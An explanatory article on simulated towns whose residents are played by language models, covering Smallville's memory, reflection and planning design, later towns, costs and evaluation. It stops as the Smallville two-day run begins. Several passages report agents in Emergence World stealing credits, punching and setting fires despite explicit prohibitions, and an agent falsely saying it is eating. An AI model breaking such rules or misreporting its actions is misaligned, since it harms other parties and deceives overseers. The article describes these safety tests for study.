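# Simulated Towns of Language-Model Residents

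## What is a simulated town of language-model residents?

A simulated town is a small software world inhabited by characters that language models play. The best-known example is Smallville, which researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023. One morning, John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper, gets up at seven, brushes his teeth, showers, has breakfast and checks the news. His son Eddy gets up at eight and, on his way out, tells John about a piece of music he has to finish that week for a class. When John's wife Mei wakes up, she asks whether Eddy has left for school, and John tells her that he has and that he is working on a composition. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) report that they wrote one paragraph about each character, covering things like job, family and opinions of the neighbours. Their software used a language model to generate the morning's events and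 dialogue.

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it answers once and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Ordinary software describes the current situation, the model replies with a decision, and the software carries out the decision and describes the new situation, with no person prompting each step. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that assembles the prompts, runs the actions and keeps track of state. A resident is an agent in a simulated town with a name, a character description and a stored past. Park and colleagues call their residents generative agents.

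A single model can play every character in a town. All twenty-five residents of Smallville ran on the same version of ChatGPT, so John and Mei differ only in the text that the software sends to the model on their behalf. This text includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each decision. It describes the character, the town's rules and the resident's current state. In Emergence World, a town that the New York company Emergence AI built in 2026, the system prompt assigns each resident a role such as explorer, conflict mediator or resource strategist. According to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the role influences how a resident describes its job but does not restrict what it can do.

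The software determines what a resident can do. In Smallville, the model wrote a sentence describing an action, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal," and the software translated it into movement on the map. In Emergence World, the software instead offers residents more than 120 tools, which are named actions such as walking to a place, sending a message, keeping a diary, hugging, punching and voting. Some tools work only under certain conditions, and the software's check of those conditions is called a runtime gate. For example, a vote fails unless the resident is at the town hall, whatever the resident has argued or intended.

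Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody scripted. The standard example is a Valentine's Day party in Smallville. The researchers gave Isabella the intention of throwing a party and gave another resident, Maria, a crush on a third. The invitations, the decorating and Maria's date came out of the residents' own exchanges. Van Duijn and colleagues call the simulation largely but not fully unscripted, since the party began with a user's prompt. Verbs like "invite" and "decide" are shorthand, as Park and colleagues note in a footnote comparing their residents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour can look believable without implying genuine agency.

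### Artificial societies before language models

Social scientists were building artificial societies decades before anyone used language models as the residents. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours tends to produce sharply separated districts. In their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had simple figures gather sugar on a grid, and the resulting distribution of wealth was very unequal. In this method, called agent-based modelling, researchers write simple rules for individuals, run many of them together, and observe how the population behaves. Others used it to study how cooperation, norms and even shared vocabularies can arise with nobody in charge.

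These models are attractive because it is easy to see what causes their results. Schelling's mechanism can be stated in one sentence, and if segregation appears on the board, that mechanism produced it. But the models represent people very simply. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSociety* that such models often represent an opinion as a number or a list of numbers, and one person's influence on another as an equation, whereas people mostly influence each other by talking.

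A separate line of work in games and animation aimed to create "believable" characters, which give an illusion of life and seem to act of their own accord. Believability depends on how a character seems to the audience, so a character can be believable without accurately modelling anyone. According to Park and colleagues, the usual technique is to write the behaviour by hand. In a finite-state machine, for instance, a character is always in one of a fixed list of states (asleep, eating, angry) and switches between them under fixed conditions. Such rules can handle simple social life, as in *The Sims*, a computer game about running a household, whose look and feel Smallville imitates.

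Scripted characters fail when something happens that the designer did not foresee. If a stove catches fire in a scripted game, the characters can respond only if someone has written a response for each one who might be in the kitchen. In Smallville, a user can type that Isabella's stove "is burning", and she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. A party shows the difference more clearly, because a designer working by hand would have to script tens of characters to invite others, remember the invitation, accept it and turn up.

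More ambitious attempts used cognitive architectures or reinforcement learning. Cognitive architectures, such as the Soar system behind simulated pilots in air-combat training, gave characters short-term and long-term memory, but the characters still chose from procedures that people had written in advance. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, produced superhuman players of *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*, but no one has written down a convincing score for life in a village.

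Language models removed much of the need to write residents' behaviour by hand. A model trained on a huge amount of human text has learned a lot about how shopkeepers, students and party hosts behave, and it can usually produce a plausible response to a narrow description of a situation. Its output is in ordinary language, so a researcher can read what one resident told another and follow how a rumour spread. But a town also needs residents who can act on a past much longer than the 2023 models could take in at once, so Park and colleagues built a memory system to handle this.

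The model's background knowledge makes it harder to tell where the residents' behavior comes from. Schelling's counters had no such knowledge built in, so any pattern they formed must have come from their interaction. When language-model residents settle on a norm, van Duijn and colleagues note, it may have arisen between them, or the model may have retrieved it from its training. The same doubt applies to the Valentine's party, because descriptions of parties are common in human writing and a model trained on them needs little help to fill in the details.

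### The main towns

The towns that come up most often are these, in order of date:

- **Smallville (2023).** Twenty-five residents, whom Park and colleagues left to interact for two days of game time.
- **AI Town (2023).** The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released it as free, open-source code, so that anyone could set up a town of their own.
- **Project Sid (2024).** The company Altera placed up to 1,000 agents in the building game *Minecraft*, where, in van Duijn and colleagues' summary, they took up trades and followed tax rules.
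- **AgentSociety (2025).** A group at Tsinghua University simulated more than 10,000 residents and about five million interactions, in a city with an economy and a transport layer.
- **Emergence World (May 2026).** Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of one town for fifteen days, ten residents in each, and changed only the language models.
- **Agentopia (June 2026).** One hundred agents live through ten simulated years, and *Agentopia* (2026) then uses those lives as material for training the model itself.

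Emergence AI has since run its town again with newer models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes eight towns that started on 29 June 2026. Seven of them used a single model each, and the eighth used a mixture. HuffPost Greece's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026) calls this run Emergence World 2 and mentions only the seven single-model towns.

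The list does not show a steady increase in scale. The durations are not comparable, since Agentopia's ten years are simulated while Emergence World's fifteen days passed in real time on a New York clock. Population is also a poor measure of progress, because every decision by a resident uses computing power, and van Duijn and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of agents, the length of the run and the accuracy of each individual's behavior. AgentSociety reached its size partly by controlling more tightly what its residents do. According to the textbook, even three residents on a Smallville-style design are computationally demanding, and *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) had to shrink both the town and the model to fit a home graphics card. The largest simulations are not towns. OASIS, a simulator with up to a million agents, models social media feeds.

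### Three purposes, and what a theft means under each

People build these towns as entertainment, as models of human communities, or as tests of how AI agents behave over time. The software can be much the same, but the same event means quite different things depending on the town's purpose.

Residents of Emergence World hold compute credits, a currency they use to refill their energy. Qubit reports that in the second run, the tool for paying someone also had a "theft" mode, and the software permanently deleted any resident that stayed at zero for twenty-four hours. A resident who was nearly out of credits could therefore take some from a neighbour.

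If the town is entertainment, the theft is a turn in the plot, and the town's author would probably welcome it. The theft should suit the thief's character and history, and the neighbour should react in a way that an audience would accept. Smallville is closest to this purpose, since Park and colleagues had games and other interactive applications in mind and judged their residents on believability. Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) presents a more recent case, Haunted Hollow, a Halloween village whose sixteen residents include vampires, a mummy and an accountant guarding his sweets. Each step uses one unit of a resident's energy, a sweet restores six, and anyone who runs out becomes a ghost. Cognizant, an IT company, also draws lessons from the village about trust between AI agents, so the purposes can overlap.

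In a model of a human community, a simulated theft represents how people behave, so it is useful only if real people in similar straits steal about as often and for similar reasons. AgentSociety is a model of this kind. Piao and colleagues used it to study polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability, and they compared its results with real-world findings. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature, describes a commercial example, the London company Artificial Societies, which builds personas modelled on real individuals to estimate how groups will react to a message or an event. Its co-founder James He says he wants a representative picture of a large group, not the best way for agents to deal with each other. By that standard, a town with no theft would be inaccurate, and so would one with an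 arson attack every day.

When researchers use a simulated town to test AI agents, the best possible result is no theft, because a theft means that an agent has broken an instruction. Akkil and colleagues prohibit theft in the town's constitution, the system prompt and the description of the tool used to steal, then count thefts, punches and arson as a measure of safety. A town lets researchers test agents for longer. Most tests last minutes or hours and involve one agent with one task, while companies want to run agents for weeks among other agents that they do not control. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, explains that the town as a whole has no goal, and that the need to earn energy keeps the agents active. Such a test does not need a simulated townscape. In AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, fifteen agents with a computer each work on real projects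 and talk in a shared group, and observers watch for much the same things.

What to count also depends on the purpose. Akkil and colleagues leave out failed attempts at theft. That makes sense for a record of harm done in the town, but less sense for judging the agents, because an agent that tries to steal and fails reveals about as much as one that succeeds.

Results obtained for one purpose need new evidence before they can be used for another. Shaastra reports that the researchers behind Smallville have founded a company, Simile, to forecast how populations respond to change. Such forecasts need a comparison with real populations, and showing that twenty-five invented characters are believable does not provide one. Similarly, Emergence World places ten copies of one model under threat of deletion. Their behavior may reveal a good deal about that model but very little about how ten hungry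 people would behave.

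## How does a written character become a resident that acts?

Park and colleagues described John Lin, the Smallville shopkeeper, in one paragraph of statements separated by semicolons. Their software stored each statement as a separate memory, which gave John his first ten. The first two cover his job and his family, and most of the others record what he knows about his neighbours. He has known Sam and Jennifer Moore for a few years, he likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno, and he has heard of Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but never met them. The rest of his starting state is his age, a few personality traits and a list of places he knows.

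These ten entries open John's memory stream, a list in plain English of everything he perceives, concludes and plans. Each entry holds a sentence, the time the software created it and the time the software last retrieved it. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each prompt has to include whatever John should remember at that moment. Much of Smallville's design is about choosing what goes into the prompt.

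The software treats the ten sentences of the character paragraph like any other records in the stream, so they become a smaller share of what it can draw on as new records accumulate. To keep John recognisable, the software regularly rebuilds a short summary of him. It searches the stream for his core characteristics, his daily occupation and his feelings about his recent progress in life. The model condenses the results, and the software adds his name, age and traits. Most prompts about John include this summary. Because it draws on the whole stream, it can change with his experience, as Park and colleagues expected it would.

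A server keeps track of each resident's location, what they are doing and which object they are using. At every time step it moves the residents, updates the objects, and sends each resident short sentences describing everyone and everything within a fixed visual range. Isabella, who works at the café, might observe that she is setting out pastries, that Maria is studying for a chemistry test over a coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. The software stores every observation, including those about objects, so a resident's memory stream soon holds far more than any one decision needs.

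### Choosing which memories to use

The software can handle a long stream by summarising all of it or by picking out a few relevant memories. Park and colleagues compare the two methods using a question about what Isabella is passionate about. She talks vaguely about collaborations, events and keeping the café clean when the model works from a summary of everything she has experienced. With a few relevant memories instead, she talks about making people feel welcome and about her Valentine's party.

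The picking follows a simple rule. Every memory gets a score,

score = recency + importance + relevance,

and the highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full. The general version of the rule multiplies each part by a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. It starts at 1 and shrinks slowly. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date.

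Relevance uses embeddings to measure how close a memory is to the current situation. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, where texts with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two arrows by multiplying their matching numbers, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. For example, the two-dimensional arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) are both 5 long, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96.

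The three parts are on different scales, so the software rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 across the memories it is comparing. It subtracts the lowest value in the set and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. In the invented example below, someone asks a resident what she is looking forward to, and her stream holds only three memories.

| Memory | Hours since last access | Recency (raw → rescaled) | Importance (raw → rescaled) | Relevance (raw → rescaled) | Score |
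|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her plan for a party | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A chat about the election | 6 | 0.970 → 0.77 | 5 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 1.65 |
| The refrigerator is idle | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The party plan wins even though it is the oldest of the three. The refrigerator gets its whole score from being recent.

Without rescaling, recency would hardly have affected the ranking. At a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a memory takes about 138 hours, nearly six days, to lose half its raw recency, so over Smallville's two days raw recency falls only to 0.79. Rescaling gives the oldest memory in the comparison a 0 and the newest a 1, however close together they are.

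A memory's score therefore depends on what else is in the stream. Suppose the same resident also has a memory that is 200 hours old, with an importance of 3 and a similarity of 0.20. That memory sets the bottom of the recency scale, so the party plan's rescaled recency rises from 0 to 0.83 and its total from 2.00 to 2.83. The election chat's total rises only to 1.84. In a long simulation, the rule separates old memories from recent ones but barely distinguishes yesterday's from this morning's.

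Retrieving a memory makes it count as recent again, so frequently used memories tend to stay in use. The model rates a memory's importance only when the memory is new, so a passing remark keeps its low rating even if it turns out to matter a week later.

Retrieval can also return only some of the memories a resident needs. When an interviewer asked Tom about Isabella's party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with her there if it took place. The software had retrieved his memory of the plan to talk but not of the invitation.

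### Drawing conclusions

A resident answers some questions badly from observations alone. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. Working only from observations, the model picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour whom Klaus saw constantly but only in passing. Maria was the better answer because she shares his interest in research, but no single record states this shared interest, so the model would have to infer it from many records of Klaus reading and Maria studying.

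Smallville uses a procedure called reflection to draw insights from a resident's records. It runs whenever the importance ratings of the resident's latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The software gives the model the resident's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it can answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software then searches the memory stream with each question. The model writes five insights from the retrieved records and cites by number the records that support each one. A typical insight is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".

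The software stores each insight in the stream with pointers to its evidence, and later searches can find it like any other memory. Reflections can build on earlier ones, forming a tree with plain observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. When the software repeated the question about the spare hour with reflections available, Klaus chose Maria.

The pointers let a researcher trace an odd belief back to its sources. But the procedure does not check that an insight follows from the records it cites, and once stored, a mistaken insight can enter later prompts alongside things the resident really saw. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026), a simulation of people living in Tokyo, uses a more cautious version. Its residents reflect once, at the end of the day. The software compares each new insight with the existing ones and adjusts them gradually, so that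 habits have to rest on repeated experience and one crowded restaurant should not make a resident avoid restaurants in general.

### Planning the day

With a memory and some conclusions, the model can produce a sensible action for any given moment, but a series of these actions can still make no sense together. Park and colleagues found that if they described Klaus, stated the time and asked the model for his next action, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

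Plans fix this by committing the resident to a schedule in advance. Eddy's planning prompt contains a summary of him, an outline of what he did on Tuesday 12 February, and the start of a numbered list for Wednesday, which the model completes. The finished plan has five to eight parts. Eddy will get up at eight, go to classes at ten, work on his composition from one to five, have dinner at 5:30, and finish his assignments and go to bed by eleven.

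The software stores this outline in the memory stream and has the model break it into hours. The composition work begins with brainstorming at one o'clock and includes a short break at four. Another pass divides the hours into pieces of five to fifteen minutes, so that the break becomes a snack, a short walk around his workspace and some tidying. Each entry in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. To save work, the software fills in the fine detail only for the near future, since the plan will probably change before evening.

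Plans are in the same stream as observations and reflections, so retrieval can return all three together. A resident deciding whether to accept an invitation can therefore retrieve a plan for tomorrow as well as a conversation from yesterday.

### Getting from words to the map

Eddy's plan now calls for "a short walk around his workspace", but the game needs a destination. Smallville stores its geography as a tree, with the whole town at the root, then areas such as houses and shops, then rooms, then objects. Each link means one thing contains another, so the software can turn any part of the tree into a sentence, such as "there is a stove in the kitchen."

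Every resident has a partial copy of this tree. It begins with the resident's home, workplace and usual shops, and grows as the resident explores. The copy can be out of date, because the software updates each place in it only when the resident returns there.

To decide where Eddy will walk, the software lists the areas he knows and has the model choose one, telling it to prefer his current area if he can do the activity there. The model chooses the Lin family's house. The software then has the model choose among the rooms and spaces of the house, and it chooses the garden. A path-finding algorithm of the kind video games have used for decades walks Eddy there.

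Objects work in a similar way. When Isabella makes an espresso, the software prompts the model for what happens to the coffee machine, then uses the answer to change the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby residents can then observe that the machine is brewing.

CityReal replaces part of this procedure with a formula. The model still picks a broad area, but each candidate place within it gets a weight that depends on the resident's beliefs about its price, crowding and past visits, and falls with distance. The weight is exp(b · f) / (1 + D)^g, where f lists the beliefs, b sets how much each belief counts, D is the distance, and g sets how strongly distance discourages a visit. The software draws a destination at random in proportion to the weights. If g is 1 and two equally attractive cafés are 1 and 3 units away, their weights are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/4, so the resident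 goes to the nearer one two times out of three.

### Reacting and talking

At 4:56 that afternoon, John is home early from work, and the server reports that he can see Eddy taking a short walk. The software has to determine whether this should interrupt John's plan.

The software first searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. It finds that Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. The software then combines John's summary, the time, the observation and this background in a prompt that ends with the question of whether John should react and how. Most observations lead to no reaction. For example, a painter who notices her own easel keeps painting. Here, the model responds that John could ask Eddy about the composition, and the software rewrites John's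 plan from that minute on.

The model then writes John's opening line, "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" The software treats this as a new event for Eddy. It searches his memory for his relationship with his father and for anything related to the question, adds the dialogue so far, and has the model write his reply. Eddy says he has been walking around the garden to clear his head. The conversation continues this way, one line at a time, until one of them decides to end it.

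John's lines and Eddy's come from different prompts, filled from different memory streams. If John knows something that Eddy does not, Eddy's prompt will not contain it until John says it or Eddy sees it. Keeping the two separate takes many calls to the model. By a rough count, this exchange needs at least eight before either of them has spoken twice, not counting the calls that rate the importance of each new memory.

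Park and colleagues separately tested whether residents need memory, reflection and planning to be believable. The later towns keep versions of all three, but their builders changed the parts that caused trouble.

### Keeping speech and action together

Smallville's architecture runs one step at a time, so a resident cannot respond to anything while the software is working out that resident's plan. In *Minecraft*, where people may be playing alongside the agents, a character that pauses to plan can fail to react to an attack. Altera's report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes a design in which ten modules run at the same time, each at its own speed. They include memory, goal generation, social awareness, speech and skill execution, and all read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Small neural networks that are not language models handle quick reflexes, while slower deliberation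 continues in the background.

Modules that run in parallel can contradict each other. If one agent, Bob, asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe, Abby's speech module might generate the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module, working independently, sends her off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Producing speech and action in a single call would keep those two outputs consistent, but Altera's researchers argue that this would not scale to agents who also control their gaze, facial expressions and limbs.

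A module called the Cognitive Controller makes all the high-level decisions. It receives only part of the agent's state, and the designers control which part. If they want sociable agents, they make sure it always includes social information. The controller broadcasts its decision to the other modules, and the speech module's output has to agree with it. Once the controller has decided that Abby will explore, she should no longer promise Bob a pickaxe.

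Another module, action awareness, compares what the agent expected an action to do with what happened. This is meant to keep false statements from causing further errors. For example, an agent that isn't eating may say it is eating a bagel when someone asks. This answer goes into later prompts, and the agent may then conclude that it doesn't need to look for food. The false statement can also spread to other agents through conversation.

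Altera tested the module by placing 25 agents far apart, with nothing in their inventories, and counting the different items they collected. Agents with the full design averaged 17 after half an hour, and those without action awareness collected fewer. Reaching this level also required GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, because older models fell short with the same architecture. The *Minecraft* server could not keep up with more than 1,000 agents, and agents sometimes stopped responding, so Altera based its analysis of culture and religion on a run with 500.

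### Plans that wait for other people

Smallville residents follow their plans by the clock. If Klaus plans lunch at noon, he goes at noon, whether or not the person he was going to meet has turned up. In *IMPACT*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness with a five-hour dinner party in a reconstructed house in Pompeii. Ten residents play the host, two guests, three enslaved servants, two cooks, a gardener and a dancer. Much of the underlying software still follows Smallville, including a searchable memory database and standard path-finding, but the model is now GPT-5.4.

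A guest at a dinner party should enter the dining room when the host leads the way, rather than at a scheduled time. Liu and colleagues therefore replace timed schedule entries with milestones. A milestone specifies an activity, an estimated duration, a place, the people who must be there, and an observable condition that ends the activity. If the estimated time runs out before the condition is met, the resident either keeps waiting or takes action.

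In one run the host's next milestone was to enjoy a dance with his guests, but the dancer was in another part of the house, waiting for someone to call her. The host told a servant to fetch her. The servant added this errand to his own plan, found her and passed on the request. Her plan already contained the performance as a future milestone, so the software activated it instead of creating a second one, and she came.

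Under this design, rank also shows in who waits. Across five runs, the guests never waited for anyone, and the host waited only for a servant to announce their arrival, for 60 minutes in total. The servants and the dancer did most of the waiting. Thirty-seven people who watched clips rated the full design as more socially believable than either a version in which residents followed the clock or one in which they could not choose to wait. The improvement comes with less freedom for the residents, since the researchers wrote the roles, the order of the evening and the rules about who may direct whom.

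### Needs and tools

A Smallville resident who stays in bed faces no consequences. Altera reports a similar limitation in its own agents, which lack strong innate drives such as survival and curiosity. Emergence World drives its residents with four needs, each on a scale from 0 to 100, which Akkil and colleagues call knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Residents restore knowledge by doing research at the library or running experiments, and self-care by going home. They gain influence through public activity, such as getting a proposal accepted or writing a blog post. Energy falls constantly, and a resident who runs out dies. Each resident starts with three compute credits to refill their energy.

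A resident could meet its need for influence by publishing worthless posts, so a hidden reviewing agent checks each post for quality, length and an illustration before it counts. Three other hidden agents administer the town hall, inspect code that residents write, and produce a daily newspaper.

The needs are numbers that ordinary code can update. Bougie and colleagues, whose Tokyo residents also have needs and budgets, calculate such numbers explicitly because language models were costly and unreliable at estimating them in early trials, and the calculations were easier to inspect.

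Emergence World divides each resident's memory into three stores. The first, episodic memory, is the most similar to Smallville's stream. The software automatically writes a time-stamped record of events, actions and dialogue there. The second is a diary, in which residents sum up their experience to read later. The third holds a label, a level of trust and a history of recent dealings for each other resident, so a resident who meets a rival after a week does not have to reconstruct their quarrel from scattered observations.

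Emergence World also leaves remembering partly to the resident, whereas in Smallville the software searches the stream before each decision. Some memories and summaries appear in every Emergence World prompt, but residents have to use a tool to retrieve anything more specific. They can also delete memories and edit the "soul", a separate list of core beliefs that the prompt treats as overriding everything else. A resident can therefore rewrite part of its own character, which John Lin could do only indirectly, through the reflections in his stream.

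The biggest change from a written character is that a Smallville resident can attempt any action that fits in a sentence, and the software tries to find a location in the town for it. This means residents can do things the town's designers never wanted. Some entered shops after they had closed at about five, and some entered a dormitory bathroom meant for one person while another resident was inside. Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would help only if the model infers from this that residents shouldn't enter when it is occupied.

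In Emergence World, every action, including speech, must be a call to a named tool, and the software discards any other text at the end of a turn. About 30 tools are always available, covering movement, messages, memory and planning. Another 40 or so appear when the resident's recent reasoning makes them relevant. A place, an event or another resident's consent can unlock up to 50 more at runtime. Residents can use research tools only at the library, file complaints only at the police station, and accept an invitation only if one exists. They cannot see the full list of tools at the start, so they have to travel to find out what they can do.

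Akkil and colleagues let residents extend the catalogue of tools, because a fixed one would limit them to what the designers thought of. A resident proposes a tool at the town hall. If 70 percent of residents approve, someone writes the code, the hidden reviewer checks it for bugs and security problems, and the administrator makes it available to everyone. Residents added just two tools this way across the five towns.

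The gates make actions depend on circumstances, but they do not make residents obey the law. A resident only has to stand close to the victim to steal credits. The rule against stealing is in the text, and the model can ignore it.

### What longer context windows change

Park and colleagues retrieved memories selectively because the full stream would distract the model and would not fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Vendors measure this window in tokens, or pieces of words. The version of ChatGPT behind Smallville had a window of about 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words.

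The reflection threshold allows a rough estimate of how much text a model would have had to accept to read all of a resident's memories. Residents reflected two or three times a day, so a day's importance ratings added up to less than about 600. Every record scores at least 1, so a resident perceived at most about 600 events a day. At 20 tokens each, two days of events come to about 24,000 tokens, plus plans and conversations. That was several times more than models could accept in 2023, but current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

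With a longer context window, a run as short as Smallville's no longer needs selective retrieval or a cached summary of each character just to fit everything in the prompt. Klaus is also less likely to repeat lunch if the prompt shows that he has just eaten. Plans are still useful because they let residents commit to being somewhere at a time others can rely on. The software around the model must still keep John's knowledge out of Eddy's prompt, prevent votes outside the town hall and make guests wait for the host.

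Recent designs still select what the model reads. Liu and colleagues retrieve memories by keyword, and Emergence World compresses older experiences and conversations into summaries. In a town that runs for weeks, the memory stream keeps growing, and the town's operator pays for every token each time the model reads it. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a study of evolving agent societies, lists GPT-5-mini, one of the models in Emergence World, at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2.00 per million written. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token history adds 2.5 cents to every decision. The five Emergence World towns logged 70,489 actions, so reading such a history before each one would cost about $1,760, excluding the tokens the model writes.

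### What a town costs

Simulating two days in Smallville took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a project to build cheaper residents, conservatively estimates the cost at $2,000. With 25 residents and 16 waking hours in each game day, that is $2.50 per resident per waking hour, or $40 per resident per game day.

Bougie and colleagues calculated a 2026 cost by running Smallville's design in their own city simulation and applying the prices of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A thousand residents cost $23.60 a day, or less than two and a half cents each. At face value, the cost of a resident has fallen about 1,700-fold in three years.

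Most of that fall in cost probably comes from using fewer tokens, not from cheaper models. When OpenAI released Smallville's model to developers in March 2023, it charged $2 per million tokens. At that price, $2,000 buys a billion tokens, or 20 million per resident per day, while the version that Bougie and colleagues ran used about 70,000. The price of a token dropped only about sixfold between the two, so the rest of the difference must come from prompting the model far less often or with much shorter prompts. Rerunning Smallville faithfully would more likely cost a few hundred dollars than one dollar.

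Better design has also reduced costs. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) reuses routine behaviour instead of generating it again, and keeps a compact record of what residents have told each other so that long conversations repeat less. Reuse works partly because residents in an unchanging town run out of new things to do, and the same study finds that a fixed environment limits how much believable behaviour they can produce. In Bougie and colleagues' comparison, this design uses less than a third as many tokens as Smallville's and costs $7.01 per thousand residents per day. The cheapest design in the comparison costs $3.46. CityReal itself costs $6.76, after a one-time expense of about $248 to fit the residents' behaviour to statistics on real people.

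Small societies can still be expensive if they run for a long time or their residents talk a lot. A full run in *Why Are We Moral?* uses about 55 million tokens and costs about $38. The model's output makes up about a quarter of those tokens but nearly three quarters of the bill. Each step also costs more than the last because the context keeps growing.

Akkil and colleagues do not give a dollar figure for Emergence World, but the workload was large enough that they used cheaper models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, instead of each company's flagship. They warn that the flagships might have behaved differently, so the results describe only the models they tested.

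## What do residents do when nobody directs them?

Park and colleagues tested Smallville by interviewing residents one at a time to see how believable their answers were, and by leaving all twenty-five alone for two game days to see what the group would do. Both tests ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023. Today's models far outperform it, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. Smallville's designers, like those of every later town, put some things in place before they stepped back, so it takes some care to separate what they supplied from what the residents added.

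### Interviewing the residents

At the end of the two days, the researchers asked residents about their lives, people and events they should remember, and their plans for the next morning. They also asked what a resident would do if its breakfast were burning, and whom it would most like to spend time with.

Four versions of the software answered each question. The full design could use every observation, reflection and plan in the resident's memory stream. Another version had no reflections, another had neither reflections nor plans, and the most limited one had no memories. For comparison, the researchers hired a crowdworker for each resident to watch a replay of its two days, look through its memory stream and write answers in its voice.

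An animator called Abigail described her acquaintance Rajiv's enthusiasm for poetry and artwork when she had her memories, but denied knowing him without them. Reflections helped when no single memory contained the answer. Maria had dealt with Wolfgang many times, but couldn't say what he might like for his birthday without reflections. When she had them, she suggested books or software for composing music mathematically.

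The researchers then recruited 100 people online and showed each a replay of one resident's life. Each person read answers to five questions, one of each kind, and ranked the five conditions from most to least believable.

To turn these rankings into scores, Park and colleagues used TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank video-game players. It extends the Elo ratings of chess to contests with more than two competitors. Every competitor has a rating and a margin of uncertainty, and a win over a strong opponent raises the rating more than a win over a weak one. Competitors with equal ratings should each win half the time. If the ratings differ, the chance that A beats B is

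P = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where μ is a rating, σ is its uncertainty, β reflects how much luck there is in a single contest, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. The last column below assumes TrueSkill's standard settings, under which every competitor starts at 25 and β is about 4.17.

| Who answered | Rating | Chance that the full design beats it |
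|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memories at all | 21.21 | 93% |

Each part of the design improved the answers, though reflection did so only to a limited extent. On these assumptions, a rater would have preferred the version without reflections about three times in ten.

Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the top and bottom ratings as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound much larger than it is. The standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the same answers would have produced a bigger number with more raters. The chance of winning is a better guide to how much people preferred the full design.

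The human baseline in the table was weak, so the table is poor evidence that the software plays the residents better than people can. The crowdworkers' answers did not rank significantly differently from those of the version with no memories, even though the crowdworkers could look up everything that had happened to the resident. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed a basic check for coherent sentences in the character's voice, and other workers had to write them again. Park and colleagues say they wanted a minimum standard of competence, not the best a person could do. A novelist who had spent a week with the character might have beaten the full design easily.

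Believability is also a limited measure, since an answer can suit a character without being what real people would say. The interviews tested what residents said they would do about a burning breakfast, but what happens in the town depends on what they actually do.

All four versions of the software answered questions about the same two days, which the residents had lived under the full design. Park and colleagues argue that this probably understates the differences between versions, since a resident without plans or reflections would have lived a less coherent life. That seems right, but they never ran the town without plans or reflections, so we can't tell from the ratings whether residents needed them to hold a party.

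### Two days in Smallville

The researchers gave Isabella a plan for a Valentine's party, Maria a crush on Klaus, and Sam the intention of running for mayor. The party would be at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven on 14 February. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy, so the researchers could track how both pieces of news spread.

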